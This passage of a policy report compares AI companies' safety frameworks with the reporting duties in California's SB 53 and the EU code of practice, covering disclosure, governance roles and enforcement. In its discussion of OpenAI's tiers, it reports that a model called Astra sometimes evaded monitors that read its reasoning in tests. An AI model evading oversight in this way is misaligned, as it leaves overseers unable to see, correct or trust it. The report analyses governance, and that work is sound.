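Google gives two reasons in its framework for limiting what it shares, even with governments: some information is security-sensitive, and some is proprietary. Security is a good reason to withhold parts of a weapons test or a method for bypassing safeguards. The proprietary reason is harder to assess, because almost anything about a commercial model might help a competitor. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google gave a third reason, that the model was still experimental, which was a better reason to publish provisional results than to publish nothing.

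The GovAI commentary asks mainly for information that none of these reasons covers, such as which committee can block a release and what happens when its members disagree. Knowing this would not help an attacker. The commentary also calls for Google to commit to outside review in specified circumstances, since the framework only provides for involving outsiders "as needed", and suggests that Google publish an overall risk assessment like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

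Google could partly achieve this without revealing anything dangerous. For each major release, it could name the body that reviewed the model, give the date of the decision and list any conditions the reviewers set. If the reviewers had insisted on the 13-day head start for defenders, for example, a one-page notice would have shown that the review changed the release. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers required the head start or the product team had already planned it.

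## California and European Union law: which parts of the reports are now compulsory

Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest AI developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release an advanced model. The European Union requires them to submit a much fuller report to a regulator, which has been able to fine them since August 2026. Neither law would require Google to publish who approved Gemini 4 Argon and on what conditions.

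### California's transparency report

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. Most of its duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

California's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A criminal who directs a model step by step through a cyberattack is arguably overseeing the model. If so, the definition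 leaves out much of the danger that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview.

Each company must write, publish and follow its own safety framework. In it, the company must explain how it sets capability thresholds, how it reviews safeguards before a release or extensive internal use, and how it uses outside assessors. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and can weaken them if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

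By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model, the company must publish a transparency report that summarises:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework
- the results
- how far outside evaluators took part
- anything else it did to follow the framework for that model

A system card can serve as this report. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law sets no safety standard, so a company that honestly summarised a test result showing serious risk would meet the publication rule, even if its own framework forbade releasing the model.

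The deadline is a clear improvement, because a delay like the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now be illegal for a model above the computing threshold. The law treats a model as deployed once any third party can use it, unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model, so calling a release experimental would probably not exempt it from the deadline.

That definition also matters for the dispute over whether Anthropic's risk analysis of Mythos Preview was late. Under SB 53, Anthropic owed a report as soon as its early partners got the model if they were mainly using it to fix their own software. If they were mainly testing it for Anthropic, no report was due yet.

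A company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. In 2024 Anthropic had said only that it expected to share such evaluations with the US government. The public cannot get the summaries, even through a records request, and each summary will have the same gaps as the assessment it is based on.

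Companies also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their frameworks. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI might use this defence for its claim that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need misalignment safeguards. The defence would not excuse a breach of the framework, even if the breach was an honest mistake.

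A company may not punish staff who assess the most serious risks for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to the Attorney General or a manager able to deal with the problem. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Anthropic's 2024 policy had no comparable protection for someone who wrote an unwelcome Capability Report.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. Every company that counts as large takes in at least that much revenue every 18 hours.

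### The European model report

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the detailed reporting rules are in a voluntary code of practice. Companies may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

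Under the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), a company gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each of its most advanced models. This is much closer to a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report than California's summary is. It must include:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold
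- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
- every relevant test result, with at least five random samples of the model's work from each test
- a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards
- the safeguards' limitations, and the kinds of attacker that security must stop
- any available reports from outside evaluators
- plans for developing the model over the next six months

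The random samples would help the AI Office notice the kind of weak testing that AI Lab Watch complained about. The justification must also include a safety margin that allows for poor tests, later gains in ability and safeguards that fail. The code does not specify the size of this margin, the same problem that led Anthropic to drop its own.

A company may develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it writes itself. For the main dangers, these criteria must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached.

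A company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, provided it first sends its reasons for going ahead with the model. The company must normally send an update every six months for its most capable models. It has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information from that summary.

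The rule about acceptable risk covers development and internal use, but developers don't have to submit a Model Report for a model that never goes on the market. In California, the confidential summaries partly fill this gap.

### Who must take responsibility

California requires only that a company describe its internal governance. The European code is more specific, and a company can satisfy it by dividing the work among four parties. A board committee or independent body oversees the system. The executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, who runs neither, monitors how they manage those risks and carries out risk assessments. An internal auditor or similar person tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

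This separation addresses a weakness in Anthropic's 2024 arrangements, which made the chief science officer the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under this model, someone who runs research can manage the risks but cannot also be the independent monitor. A company may choose a different structure if it can show that the structure suits its organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) treats this as the part of the code's governance rules most in need of clarification and provides a checklist.

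### OpenAI's framework for both regimes

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It serves as OpenAI's legally required framework in California and as the public summary of a fuller framework in the EU. OpenAI prepares one report for both regimes and publishes details in its system cards.

The framework has three tiers of danger. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. Loss of control has its own tiers, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory, and harmful manipulation has no tiers yet.

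In several places OpenAI describes its duties more loosely than the legal texts do.

| Subject | Law or code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | California: catastrophic risk from internal use in general | Covers internal models "in some cases", for risks from getting around oversight |
| Six-month updates | EU: send one unless an exception applies, such as no change in the model | Decide whether to update, with an exception if abilities have not "materially" changed |
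| Responsibility | EU: four roles | Gives oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for release decisions |
| Cyber tiers | EU: at least one that the model has not reached | Three, with the top one almost identical to Critical |

The last row became a problem in September, when OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. Astra had apparently reached the top cyber tier under OpenAI's definitions, so the company needed a fourth tier. It may have added one to the unpublished European version of its framework, which may also be stricter on the other points.

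*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra did not assign a tier to any danger. OpenAI had instead assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, and it said it was confident it had complied.

For cyberattacks, the complaint is mostly about labels, since "Critical" conveys nearly the same information as "Tier 3". The complaint is much stronger for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not track as a separate danger. A model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control if it matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Astra had sometimes evaded such monitors in tests, so its tier would have been informative. California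 law required OpenAI to publish a summary of any loss-of-control assessment it made of Astra under the new framework, and if it made none, it may have broken the framework.

OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model is in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which is separate from the framework that California enforces. Breaking the promise would therefore not necessarily violate the enforced framework, though the ban on misleading statements still applies to what OpenAI tells the public about it. Anthropic also separated its legal and voluntary documents in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Google can put the summaries that California requires in the safety reports it already publishes on major models.

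### The legal minimum and the voluntary reports

| Item | Voluntary practice | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Full evidence for decision-makers, selected results for the public | Public summary of assessments and results | All relevant results and samples, to the AI Office |
| Safeguards | Internal argument that they are sufficient | Public summary of steps taken under the framework | Description, reasons they are adequate, limitations |
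| Remaining risk | Executives or a governance body judge it | No separate argument | Detailed justification with a safety margin |
| How the company decided | Mostly unpublished | General description of governance | Explanation to the AI Office |
| Outside evaluators | Usually the company's choice | State how far they took part | Required unless an exception applies |
| Models in internal use only | Anthropic publishes an analysis of some | Confidential summary of any assessment | No Model Report |
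| Stopping a release | Depends on the company's policy | Only if its legal framework requires it | Required if the company finds the risk unacceptable |

Neither California nor the EU requires companies to publish a full assessment like those in Anthropic's Risk Reports, give employees a copy, or tell the public what test result would have stopped a release. Companies also do not have to record an internal reviewer's dissent in either report. Neither regime includes Anthropic's old rule that a model counts as crossing a threshold if there is doubt about whether it has. The European safety margin serves a similar purpose, but the company decides how much doubt the margin allows for.

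### Enforcement and late changes

The EU's reporting duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and its power to enforce them began a year later. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission can also demand access to a model, require safeguards or ask a company to withdraw the model, but it prefers to begin with technical discussions.

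According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for companies that make the most advanced models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

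These requests test whether the regulator can learn more than companies volunteer. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Uuk describes an open letter warning that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and calling for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. A detailed Model Report is of limited use if the regulator cannot check the tests in it. By early December there was no public sign of a fine.

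California has been more confrontational, but the caption of its Department of Justice's November complaint against OpenAI cites only laws older than SB 53. As of early December, there was no public sign of a penalty under SB 53.

Gao reports that in 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models still took effect on time.

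*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that companies in the United States began adopting a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump in the autumn. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A voluntary framework would not normally preempt state law, but an act of Congress could.
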